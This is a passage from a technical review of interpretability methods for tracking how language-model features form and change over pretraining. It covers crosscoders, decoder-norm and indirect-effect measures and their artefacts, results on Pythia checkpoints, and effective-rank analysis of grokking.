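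This design separates a feature's identity, which depends on the tokens that activate it, from its direction. In the earlier example where training rotated a two-activation layer by an angle θ, a crosscoder could represent *y* = +1 with the column (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and (cos θ, sin θ) at the second. Both columns have length 1, so the feature does not appear to die when the layer rotates. If the feature did not exist at the first checkpoint, a column there would only add to the error and the penalty, so training should shrink it towards zero. The column's length, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

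Ge and colleagues tested this interpretation with linear probes. For each feature in a 6,144-feature crosscoder, they trained a separate probe at each checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the feature was active. Probe error fell as the decoder norm rose. The correlation varied between features but averaged −0.87, so the decoder norm is a good guide to how easily a linear probe can detect a feature.

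The shared list of activations is also a limitation. If a feature responds to dogs early in training and to all animals later, the crosscoder cannot give that feature different sets of active tokens at the two checkpoints, except by switching off weak activations. It has to split the change among several features or reconstruct one checkpoint less accurately. A crosscoder needs all its checkpoints before it can start, so unlike SAE-Track, it cannot follow a run live.

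Crosscoders also take a lot of compute to train, because each additional checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder. Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders on only two or three checkpoints at a time.

| Approach | What links the features over time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | Matching after training | Splits and seed differences look like births and deaths |
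| Final dictionary applied backwards | The same encoder throughout | Misses features that rotated or disappeared |
| SAE-Track | Each dictionary starts from the one before | A numbered feature can change meaning |
| Crosscoder | Shared feature activations | Cost, and a fixed pattern of activity |

### Measuring presence and importance

Bayazit and colleagues use two measures to compare a feature across checkpoints. The relative decoder norm is the later checkpoint's share of the feature's total decoder norm:

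‖dᵢ(2)‖ / (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖).

If a feature's decoder norm is 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, its relative decoder norm is 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the feature is mostly specific to the later checkpoint. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong at both. Norms of 0.001 and 0.009 would also give 0.9, so the ratio needs to be read together with the norms.

Papers define this measure differently. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two norms by the larger norm, add 1 and halve the result. For norms of 0.1 and 0.9, this gives 0.94 instead of 0.9, so a cut-off for calling a feature new does not carry over from one paper to another. The measure can also skew towards a checkpoint whose activations are larger overall, as Minder and colleagues saw in a chat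 model. Rescaling each checkpoint's data before training, as He and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

The relative decoder norm does not show whether the network uses the feature for a given task. To test this, Bayazit and colleagues start from the indirect effect, which is the change in a model's output measure caused by ablating one internal unit. Their output measure is the log probability of a wrong answer minus that of the right one. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 0.50 and "is" a probability of 0.25. The measure is ln(0.25/0.50) = −0.69. If setting a plural-noun feature to zero changes the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.30, the measure rises to −0.29. The indirect effect is 0.40, and its positive sign means the feature was helping the model choose the right verb.

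Ablating features one by one would take too long with 16,384 of them, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate each effect by adding up gradients as the feature's activity goes from its actual value to zero. They call a checkpoint's share of the total the relative indirect effect. For three checkpoints, checkpoint c's share is

|IEᵢ(c)| / (|IEᵢ(1)| + |IEᵢ(2)| + |IEᵢ(3)|).

If the effects are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.09, they add up to 0.20, so the shares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The feature contributes little at the first checkpoint and equal, larger amounts at the other two.

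The vertical bars remove the sign, so effects of 0.02, −0.09 and 0.09 would give the same shares as 0.02, 0.09 and 0.09, even though the feature makes the model worse at the second checkpoint in the first case. Tiny effects can also produce large shares. Bayazit and colleagues limit this second problem by first selecting the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

A feature's decoder norm and its indirect effect don't always change together. If the norm is the same at two checkpoints but the indirect effect is much larger at the second, the later layers have probably learned to use information that was already there.

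### A direct comparison on Pythia-160M

He and colleagues compared three kinds of dictionary on the same 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The dictionaries reconstruct the rows of the model's readout matrix rather than its activations. Each row holds the weights for one of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. The table gives results for dictionaries with 8,192 features. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than using the average row for every token.

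| Dictionary | Parameters | Explained variance | Features active per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint only | 12.6 million | 0.79 at the final checkpoint, poor at early ones | 13% |
| One for each checkpoint | 12.6 million each | 0.73 to 0.82 | 11 to 14% |
| One spanning all checkpoints | 403 million | 0.78 overall | 2.5% |

The dictionary spanning all checkpoints reconstructs the readout nearly as well as the separate ones, with far fewer active features and without any matching. It has 403 million parameters, which is 32 times as many as a single-checkpoint dictionary and the same as the 32 separate dictionaries combined.

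The difference in the number of active features is less conclusive because He and colleagues trained the spanning dictionary for 300 passes through the data and the separate ones for 100. They also used a weaker sparsity penalty for the final checkpoint's dictionary. When Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders and separate autoencoders with identical settings, both explained similar amounts of variance and had similar numbers of active features at each checkpoint. The crosscoder's clearest advantage is therefore that it keeps the same features over time.

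The dictionary that He and colleagues prefer for this model has 24,576 features and explains 92 per cent of the variance, but it has 1.21 billion parameters. That is over seven times as many as the model it describes has, and nearly as many as the 1.24 billion numbers in the 32 readout matrices. The 92 per cent comes from the same rows they used to train the dictionary, so it could partly reflect memorisation.

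### Births and deaths that the sparsity penalty creates

The L1 penalty can erase a weak feature from one checkpoint. Suppose that a feature contributes 0.2 to the activations at an early checkpoint and 1.0 at a late one whenever it is active. If the true contribution is s and the crosscoder reconstructs it as u, the cost at that checkpoint is

(s − u)² + λu.

This is lowest when u = s − λ/2, or u = 0 if that number is negative. With λ = 0.4, the late contribution shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, and the early one shrinks from 0.2 to zero. The relative decoder norm is then 1.0, as if the feature were completely new, while the true contributions would give 1.0/1.2 = 0.83. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

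Crosscoders can also show latent decoupling, in which a feature seems to belong to only one model although other dictionary entries represent it in the other model. For example, a crosscoder could represent a feature with one entry whose decoder norm is 1 at both checkpoints, or with two entries that are active on the same tokens, each with a norm of 1 at a different checkpoint. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, but the second looks like one feature disappearing and another forming.

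To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues use a method they call latent scaling. They take a feature that seems specific to the late model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations:

β = Σₓ f(x) (d · h(x)) / Σₓ f(x)² ‖d‖².

Here the sums run over tokens x, and d is the feature's late decoder column. The ratio of the early model's β to the late model's is close to zero if only the late model has the feature, and close to one if it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.2, so the early model does have the feature. To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, one can repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's early reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. A decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction because other entries represent it, while a shrunken one appears in the error.

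Minder and colleagues tested this on the original and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature contributions in each batch of text (here an average of 100 per token) and doesn't penalize decoder norms. Splitting a shared feature into two entries would use up two of these contributions instead of one. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as chat-specific passed the test.

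The researchers also added features to the original model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them into a higher and a lower half by that measure. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, adding the higher half closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's normal output, compared with 6 per cent for the lower half. Ranking by relative norm did not identify the useful features in the L1 crosscoder.

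These tests concern fine-tuning, but the same problems could affect studies of pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues give a crosscoder loss that includes an L1 penalty on decoder norms. Their relative indirect effect would not reveal shrinkage, because a feature with a decoder norm of zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so ablating it has no effect. Ge and colleagues use a tanh-based penalty, which levels off for large contributions and so puts less pressure on strong features to shrink. Latent scaling would be a useful additional check for both kinds of crosscoder.

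### Other ways a dictionary can mislead

A larger dictionary may split a smaller dictionary's feature into several. Ge and colleagues argue that splitting a feature across checkpoints gains a crosscoder little, since it uses up capacity, but they did find rare cases among very active features. The resulting features had similar meanings and directions but were active on slightly different tokens. In He and colleagues' dictionaries for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of features that were strong early and then declined was 41 per cent with a dictionary of 8,192 features, but only 24 per cent with one of 24,576. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with dictionaries of different sizes. Before reporting that a feature has died, they should also check whether another feature with a similar direction becomes active on the same tokens.

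A feature can also die in the dictionary while it survives in the network. If a feature is inactive on every input, ReLU passes no gradient to it, so further training on the same inputs cannot revive it. Xu and colleagues exclude features that are never or hardly ever active. Ge and colleagues instead use an activation rule that depends on the decoder norm. If zᵢ is the sum inside the ReLU for feature i, the feature is active at checkpoint c only when

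zᵢ ‖dᵢ(c)‖ > tᵢ,

where tᵢ is a learned threshold. The same feature can therefore be active at one checkpoint and silent at another. This leaves small decoder norms at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so when Ge and colleagues measure a feature's lifetime, they count only checkpoints where the norm is above 0.3. The number of tokens that activate the feature at each checkpoint is a useful second check.

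Retraining the dictionary with another random seed can show whether a feature's birth or death recurs. He and colleagues did this five times with the 8,192-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M, and the share of features that declined after an early peak stayed between 45.6 and 46.1 per cent. Different features could produce the same share, so this does not show that the individual features were the same each time. To make a claim about one feature, researchers need to find its match in each new dictionary and compare when it appears or disappears.

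The sparsity setting mattered much more than the seed. When He and colleagues increased the penalty weight from 0.3 to 1.8, the share of declining features fell to 6.8 per cent, while the share that persisted through training rose from below 1 per cent to 83 per cent. The higher-penalty runs also used an extra loss to revive dead features, but the share changed steadily as the penalty increased. But in 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries, the period of greatest change fell between the same two steps. The timing of widespread change is therefore much more reliable than a count of the features that appear or disappear.

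Early checkpoints raise a further problem, because sparse autoencoders work poorly on networks with random weights. If the dictionary reconstructs an early checkpoint's activations badly, it may miss a feature that is present in the network. Bayazit and colleagues checked the quality of their reconstructions by substituting them for the original activations and measuring how much the model's loss increased. Across three random seeds, the increase was mostly below 0.2, even at their early checkpoints.

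Explained variance alone would not be enough to judge a dictionary's fit. The 8,192-feature dictionary from He and colleagues explains about 78 per cent of the variance in the readout of Pythia-160M, but using its reconstruction at the final checkpoint raised the model's loss by 3.76 per token. The reconstruction preserved the pattern of scores but not their scale. Researchers should measure the increase in loss separately at each checkpoint, because an average could hide a poor fit to the earliest checkpoints.

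The choice of checkpoints can also make a whole class of features disappear. When He and colleagues trained another dictionary on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model without any checkpoints before step 256, the share of features that declined after an early peak dropped from 24 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The missing early part of each curve does not alone explain the drop, because the share was still 25 per cent when they kept the original dictionary and ignored its values before step 256. Including the early checkpoints had changed which features the dictionary learned, so a study that starts late in training cannot show that few features die.

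When checkpoints are far apart, it is hard to tell when a feature first appeared, as it is with a jump in accuracy. Researchers can train new dictionaries on different sets of checkpoints to see whether a result depends on which checkpoints they chose.

He and colleagues also tested their dictionaries on eight checkpoints left out of training, by averaging the encoder and decoder weights for the checkpoints on either side. For the smaller Pythia-160M dictionary, explained variance stayed within 0.011 of its value on the training checkpoints. But all eight came from step 10,000 or later, so the test doesn't cover the early period when the readout changed most.

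Even if a feature passes all these checks, it may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an existing one that has become active on different inputs. To look for an earlier version, researchers can train a new probe on the earlier checkpoint to predict which tokens activate the later feature. If the probe succeeds, the information was already available, and the feature may only seem new because the network changed how it represents or uses that information.

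## What have feature studies found in language-model pretraining?

Most of the evidence on how features develop in language models comes from Pythia, which has more checkpoints from the first few thousand steps than most public model suites. Several studies report that a Pythia model's features reorganise around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their findings differ more on how long features last and which ones the model relies on.

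### When most features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covered 32 checkpoints and was trained on 800 million tokens. The crosscoders for the smaller model had between 6,144 and 98,304 features, and the one for the larger model had 32,768.

The decoder norms, which indicate how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint, follow two common patterns. Some features exist before training, and their norms drop sharply and recover around step 128, then decline gradually. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, mostly begin to form around step 1,000. Some form abruptly and others slowly, and they peak at widely different times, many of them much later than step 1,000.

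Most emergent features last once they form, and are present at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 66 per cent, because only 21 checkpoints come from that step or later. Feature directions change drastically around step 1,000, then rotate slowly enough that the final directions still resemble those from just after the change.

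Ge and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested two copies of the smaller model with other random seeds, when they used different text for the crosscoder, and when they used only 16 checkpoints. Emergent features also appeared around step 1,000 in a GPT-2 model from Stanford. That model is not part of Pythia, so this result is better evidence that the pattern is general. In the first two layers of the smaller Pythia model, however, most features existed from the start.

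Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, also found rapid early change, using separate sparse autoencoders instead of a crosscoder. They studied four layers of the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features at neighbouring checkpoints if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5, and counted unmatched features as births or deaths. By their estimate, features appeared, disappeared and changed about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards.

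Part of that difference comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first comparison covers 1,000 steps and the second covers 9,000, so the rate per step would fall ninefold even if both found the same number of unmatched features. The published counts weight each event by the number of tokens it affects. From the first comparison to the second, the total fell by a factor of 6.4 in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger one. After multiplying by nine, the rate per step fell by factors of 57 and 38. The slowdown is probably real, but only the factor of four to six is clear evidence for it. The study has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so it also cannot show when in that interval the changes happened.

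### What the model learns before then

The loss falls quickly before most emergent features exist. To find out what the model was learning, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with two simple statistics of the text: how common each token is, and how common it is after each possible preceding token. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

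which is zero when the model's distribution P equals the true distribution Q. Both divergences reached low values early in training. The loss at that point was close to the lowest value a model could reach using these statistics alone. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

They also measured how much the features overlap in activation space. The dimensionality of feature i, with decoder direction dᵢ and the same direction rescaled to length 1, d̂ᵢ, is

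Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)².

Two features of equal length at right angles have a dimensionality of 1 each, for a total of 2. If they point the same way, each has ½ and the total is 1. In both Pythia models, total dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point. Ge and colleagues suggest that training compresses the initial features to make room for new ones. The total reached about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in the smaller model and a lower share in the larger one, probably because the larger model's dictionary was too small. The fall and rise are therefore more informative than the final values.

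A similar fall and rise appears without any dictionary. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of last-layer activations for the final token of 15,000 text sequences. They also fitted a power law, in which the variance along the i-th largest direction is proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means that fewer directions dominate. Models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families went through three phases:

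| Phase | Change in the activations | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Collapse onto a few directions while the learning rate rises | Repetitive output that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Effective rank grows two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match short phrases in the training text |
| Compression-seeking | Variance concentrates along the leading directions | Most of the improvement on factual questions |

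Li and colleagues measured phrase memorisation in Pythia by comparing its predictions with those of a program. The program finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts what followed it there. About 89 per cent of those endings were no more than five tokens long. Pythia's predictions agreed most closely with the program's late in the entropy-seeking phase. Together with Ge and colleagues' result, this suggests that models first learn how common single tokens and pairs are, then short phrases, and later how to use more distant text.

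Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model where some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer activation dimensions than tokens. Both conditions also hold in language models, and removing either one eliminated the compression phase. This shows one way the phases could arise, but a linear model may leave out other causes. Li and colleagues describe their findings on full-sized models as mainly correlational.

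### The order in which features appear

Simple features tend to appear before complex ones, but the correlation is weak. Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature peaked, so timing accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in complexity.

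Different types of feature appeared in a clearer order in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Features that depend on the preceding token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features and features for specific contexts appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features respond when a token repeats and help predict the token that followed it earlier.

The dates for induction features are surprisingly late, given that induction heads form at about 2.5 billion tokens, near step 1,200. One possible reason is that a crosscoder can split a feature over time, using different dictionary entries for it in different parts of training. In the largest dictionary for the smaller model, three features responded to long passages of repeated text, each present in a different part of training. Larger dictionaries contained more of these features, but after step 2,000, almost exactly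 one was present at any checkpoint. A late date may therefore show when the crosscoder switched to a new entry for a pattern the model had represented long before.

Bayazit and colleagues tracked subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. For Pythia and OLMo, they used sentence beginnings from BLiMP, a grammar test in which the model should prefer, for example, "The octopi have" to "The octopi has". They chose checkpoints by looking for shifts in accuracy or in the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints.

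Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 and 2,000. The curve had a smaller bend at 1 billion tokens, by which point the model could handle some types of sentence, such as those with irregular plurals. It mastered sentences with a distracting clause only by 4 billion. Bayazit and colleagues therefore studied checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the end of training). This table shows some of the features they found with a crosscoder for the last three checkpoints. The shares are relative indirect effects, which compare how much a feature affects agreement at each checkpoint.

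| What activates the feature | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical classes. Their full list of features supports this best between 1 and 4 billion tokens of training, when features for regular plural nouns replace features for specific endings. The later features support it less well. Of the nine listed as specific to the final checkpoint, two detect line breaks, three detect names and one has no clear meaning. The feature descriptions are also partly subjective, although the annotators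 wrote them without seeing the relative indirect effects.

### Which features the model relies on

Relative indirect effects are estimates based on gradients, so Bayazit and colleagues checked them by ablating the ten most important features for each type of sentence, one at a time. In Pythia, the relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative damage from ablation at the two checkpoints. The correlation for the relative decoder norm was 0.79, so it indicates less reliably when a task depends on a feature.

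Ge and colleagues tested whether a small group of features could account for a whole task. They used 1,000 examples each of several agreement tasks, an induction task, and sentences that break off before a name. For example, if Mary and John are out together and John hands someone a drink, the missing name should be "Mary". They ranked the features in one layer of the smaller model by estimated effect, averaged over all checkpoints, then removed either the top features or all the others.

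Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt performance on agreement and induction, and keeping only those features recovered most of it. Removing random features instead did much less harm to agreement across a phrase, as in "The teachers near the desk are". On the sentences about Mary and John, removing the top features badly hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues think this task needs more interacting features than their ranking identified.

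That example also shows a circuit changing during training. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three of the later features each made the largest contribution at a different point in training. The model's method for solving the task apparently kept changing, although some of these changes could be another case of the crosscoder splitting a feature.

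Stecher and colleagues asked whether long-lived features matter more than others. They defined a carrier as a feature with a stable match in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in the 160-million-parameter model, 37 of which were present by step 1,000, and 49 in the 410-million-parameter model, 29 of which were present by then. They call the carriers a scaffold for the rest of the representation.

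The early dates depend partly on the definition, because a feature must appear by step 40,000 to be present in four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter definitions strengthen the result, and that every carrier present in all six checkpoints had formed by step 1,000. But step 1,000 is one of those six checkpoints, so any carrier present in all six must have formed by then.

To test the carriers' importance, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from the four layers at once and measured the increase in the model's loss. They repeated this with two comparison groups of about the same size. One group consisted of less persistent features, which activate on a similarly broad range of tokens but last for fewer checkpoints. The other consisted of narrow features, which do not contain any other feature's activation pattern and which the researchers matched to the carriers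 by layer and frequency. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Features removed | Extra loss, 160 million | Extra loss, 410 million |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent features | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, removing the carriers clearly raised the loss most. In the smaller one, the intervals for carriers and less persistent features overlap. Removing 19 of its carriers, which mostly respond to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and web-page code, raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which were easier to interpret, raised it by only 0.001. The smaller model's result therefore mainly reflects how it handles irregular text.

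### Why joint and single-feature ablation disagree

When Stecher and colleagues removed features one at a time, they found no significant difference in importance between groups. A difference appeared only when they removed many together, which redundancy could explain. Suppose a model can detect the start of a sentence from either an early-layer feature or a later-layer one. Removing either might raise the loss by 0.01, because the other still works, while removing both raises it by 0.5. The two single effects add up to 0.02, a twenty-fifth of the joint effect.

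Stecher and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their two tests differ in other ways. In the single-feature test, they divided the carriers into three groups by position in the hierarchy and compared the groups with one another. In the joint test, they compared carriers with other features. The single-feature test therefore could not have found the difference that the joint test did. With about 17 carriers in each group, the single-feature test could also easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

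The single-feature test also measured damage only on tokens where a feature was active, so it didn't account for how often the feature was active. If two features each add 0.1 to the loss on every token where they are active, one active on 5 per cent of tokens adds 0.005 to the average loss, and one active on 1 per cent adds 0.001. Differences in frequency could contribute to the gap between carriers and less persistent features. They should explain less of the gap between carriers and narrow features, because those groups were matched on frequency.

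To test for redundancy, researchers could remove the carriers and comparison features one at a time and measure the change in average loss on the same text. They could then add up the changes for each group and compare the sum with the change from removing the whole group at once. If the joint effect exceeded the sum by much more for carriers than for the other groups, redundancy would be a good explanation.

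### What changes after accuracy levels off

In Pythia, agreement accuracy stayed roughly level from 4 billion tokens to the end of training, but the features that contributed to it kept changing. Bayazit and colleagues compared the 100 features with the largest effects on agreement at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Many mattered at both of the later checkpoints, while other groups mattered almost exclusively at one. But the crosscoder may have missed more of the final model than of the earlier checkpoints. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion.

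The other two models also kept changing. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations continued to shift until 3 trillion. BLOOM did about as well on agreement at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion, yet its languages shared more of their ten most important features at the later checkpoint. The overlap was greatest among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

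Bayazit and colleagues interpret the BLOOM result as language-specific features merging into shared ones. Their individual examples are mixed. A feature for relative pronouns in five languages was about equally important at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, while a feature for plural nouns in six languages mattered mostly at 6 billion. The overlap counts are better evidence that the languages' features grew more similar, but they do not show that any particular features merged.

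Some of these changes may be settling, since the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms can grow without changing accuracy. But the model is also learning other things that may use the same features. In Li and colleagues' Pythia models, accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose suddenly around the time phrase memorisation levelled off, and most of the improvement came during the compression-seeking phase.

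The compression may not improve the answers. When Li and colleagues removed the ten leading directions from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model's activations, its accuracy on four-option science questions rose only slightly, from 83.8 to 84.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent, slightly below chance, when they kept only those ten directions. The model depends heavily on the many weaker directions, even though the leading ones account for most of the variance.

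Stecher and colleagues also describe an abrupt change late in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of the 160-million-parameter model fell from 612 to 39, while the loss continued to decrease steadily. The count alone would be weak evidence, because the dictionary reconstructed that layer very poorly afterwards. But the raw activations also changed, with their average length rising from 62 to 99 and the largest single activation falling from 108 to 15. The last layer of the larger model showed no such abrupt change.

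### How well the studies agree

The studies' estimates for Pythia overlap, although they measure different things. He and colleagues add a date from the readout matrix.

| Study | Pythia models | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 160 million, 6.9 billion | Most emergent features begin to form and directions turn | Around step 1,000 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 1 billion | Agreement accuracy rises from about 50% to over 90% | About steps 64 to 2,000 |
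| Stecher and colleagues | 160 million, 410 million | Most carriers appear | By step 1,000 |
| He and colleagues | 160 million, 1 billion, 6.9 billion | The readout reorganises | Steps 512 to about 1,600 |
| Li and colleagues | 160 million to 12 billion | Activations collapse, then expand | Collapse while the learning rate rises |

An early reorganisation is the best-supported finding. It appears in crosscoder features, raw activations, readout weights and grammar scores, so it cannot be an artefact of a single dictionary. Its exact date is less certain because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a change anywhere in that gap first becomes visible at step 1,000. Pythia's learning rate also rises until about step 1,430, and the shared training schedule may be one reason the dates coincide.

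The readout can also affect when an ability appears. At step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When He and colleagues applied the final checkpoint's readout to the same activations, "are" scored higher. Some of the rise in agreement accuracy may therefore come from the readout learning to use information that the model already represents. In small models that He and colleagues trained from scratch, raising only the readout's learning rate made the models' answers reflect that information sooner.

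The studies differ most on how long features last. Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features persist, while Stecher and colleagues found that features active in a narrow range of contexts rarely do. In the 160-million-parameter model, 0.6 per cent of the narrowest features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 43 per cent of the broadest.

The difference could come from the dictionaries. A crosscoder uses one entry for a feature at every checkpoint, which makes features more likely to appear persistent. With separate dictionaries, a feature has to be matched five times in a row to count as surviving from step 1,000 to the end. If each narrow feature had a 36 per cent chance of being matched each time, only 0.6 per cent would pass all five matches, even if the network kept every one. The dictionaries also differed in training data. Ge and colleagues used 800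 million tokens, while Stecher and colleagues trained each dictionary on at most 256,000 activations. Their carrier counts varied by no more than 12 per cent across model seeds, but a matching error that was similar across seeds could also produce that result.

The number of carriers also depends on which features the study counts. Stecher and colleagues ignored features active on fewer than 0.5 per cent of tokens, which left 2,408 of the smaller model's roughly 197,000 dictionary entries at the end of training. A feature for a noun such as "woman" would almost certainly be too rare to be included. The scaffold of about 50 features therefore describes only very common patterns.

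Stecher and colleagues' claim that features settle on what they respond to before they settle on a direction has a similar weakness. At step 1,000, the carriers' activation patterns already resembled their final patterns, while their directions did not. But the carriers had been selected for stable activation patterns, not for stable directions. The finding that directions settle late is more convincing, because Ge and colleagues also saw feature directions turn at about step 1,000 and continue to rotate afterwards.

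Researchers could train two dictionaries with different seeds on the same checkpoint to measure how often features fail to match when the network has not changed. They could then subtract that failure rate from the measured rates at which features appear and disappear between checkpoints.

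## Do general measures of geometry and complexity mark the transition?

General measures of geometry and complexity need at most the network's weights, activations and loss, so researchers can compute them without knowing how the network solves its task. They include how many directions a weight matrix uses, what shape a set of activations forms, and how quickly the loss rises as the weights move. By contrast, restricted loss requires a known circuit, a probe requires labels, and a crosscoder requires training a large dictionary. If a general measure always changed at a sudden transition, researchers could use it to find transitions in networks that nobody has reverse-engineered. These measures do change in small networks that grok, but the timing depends heavily on the measure and on how researchers date the change.

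### Effective rank

A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are these amounts for a particular set of directions at right angles to one another. The ordinary rank counts the singular values that are not zero, which is uninformative for a trained network because nearly all of them are at least slightly above zero. Effective rank takes their relative sizes into account. It is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

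pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If a matrix has four equal singular values, each share pᵢ is 0.25, the entropy is log 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the effective rank is about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

Effective rank avoids the correspondence problem because rotating a representation leaves its singular values unchanged. It also does not depend on the overall size of the weights. But the weaker directions can still be useful when effective rank is low, as Li and colleagues' experiment on Pythia's leading directions showed.

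Some papers square the singular values before computing the shares, which gives the largest ones more influence. For singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3.5 without squaring and 2.3 with it, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

### Compression after onset

Truong mainly uses the squared version, to test whether a value measured at onset describes the finished network. In the main experiments, Truong trained a two-layer feedforward network on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six random seeds per setting. To vary the speed of grokking, Truong held the overall size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size they reach at onset in ordinary training.

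On addition, the embedding's effective rank at onset was similar for the two settings, about 46 with a multiple of 1.00 and 48 with a multiple of 1.05. By the end of training, it was about 42 with a multiple of 1.00 but only 12 with a multiple of 1.05, so the ranks at onset did not predict this difference in the complexity of the final solutions.

Effective rank at onset was three to five times its final value in this feedforward network, but only 1.3 to 1.5 times in a one-layer transformer. The fall after onset does not depend on fixing the size of the weights. With ordinary weight decay, the feedforward network's median effective rank fell from 37 to 18 on addition, and from 23 to 3 on telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

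Truong turned the procedure into an audit that other researchers can run on their own training logs:

1. Date onset as the first step at which median test accuracy reaches 90 per cent.
2. Estimate the final effective rank from the last tenth of the run, and check that it has levelled off.
3. Date compression as the first step after onset at which effective rank has completed 90 per cent of its fall from the onset value to the final value. If it falls from 50 to 7, this is the first step at or below 11.3.
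4. Flag runs that end before they reach that point.
5. Set aside settings in which the network never fully generalises or its effective rank hardly falls. The setting that went from 46 to 42 fails this test.
6. Compare the timing across settings only if enough of them remain and the correlation between setting and timing is defined.

The check in step 2 matters because the final value can also be temporary. With weak weight decay, the feedforward network reached onset at an effective rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while. Its weights then roughly doubled in size, and the effective rank fell to about 4. Truong also tested the software on nine artificial cases, such as runs that compress before onset. One test caught a version that reported a shared timing for onset and compression when the correlation used to judge this was undefined.

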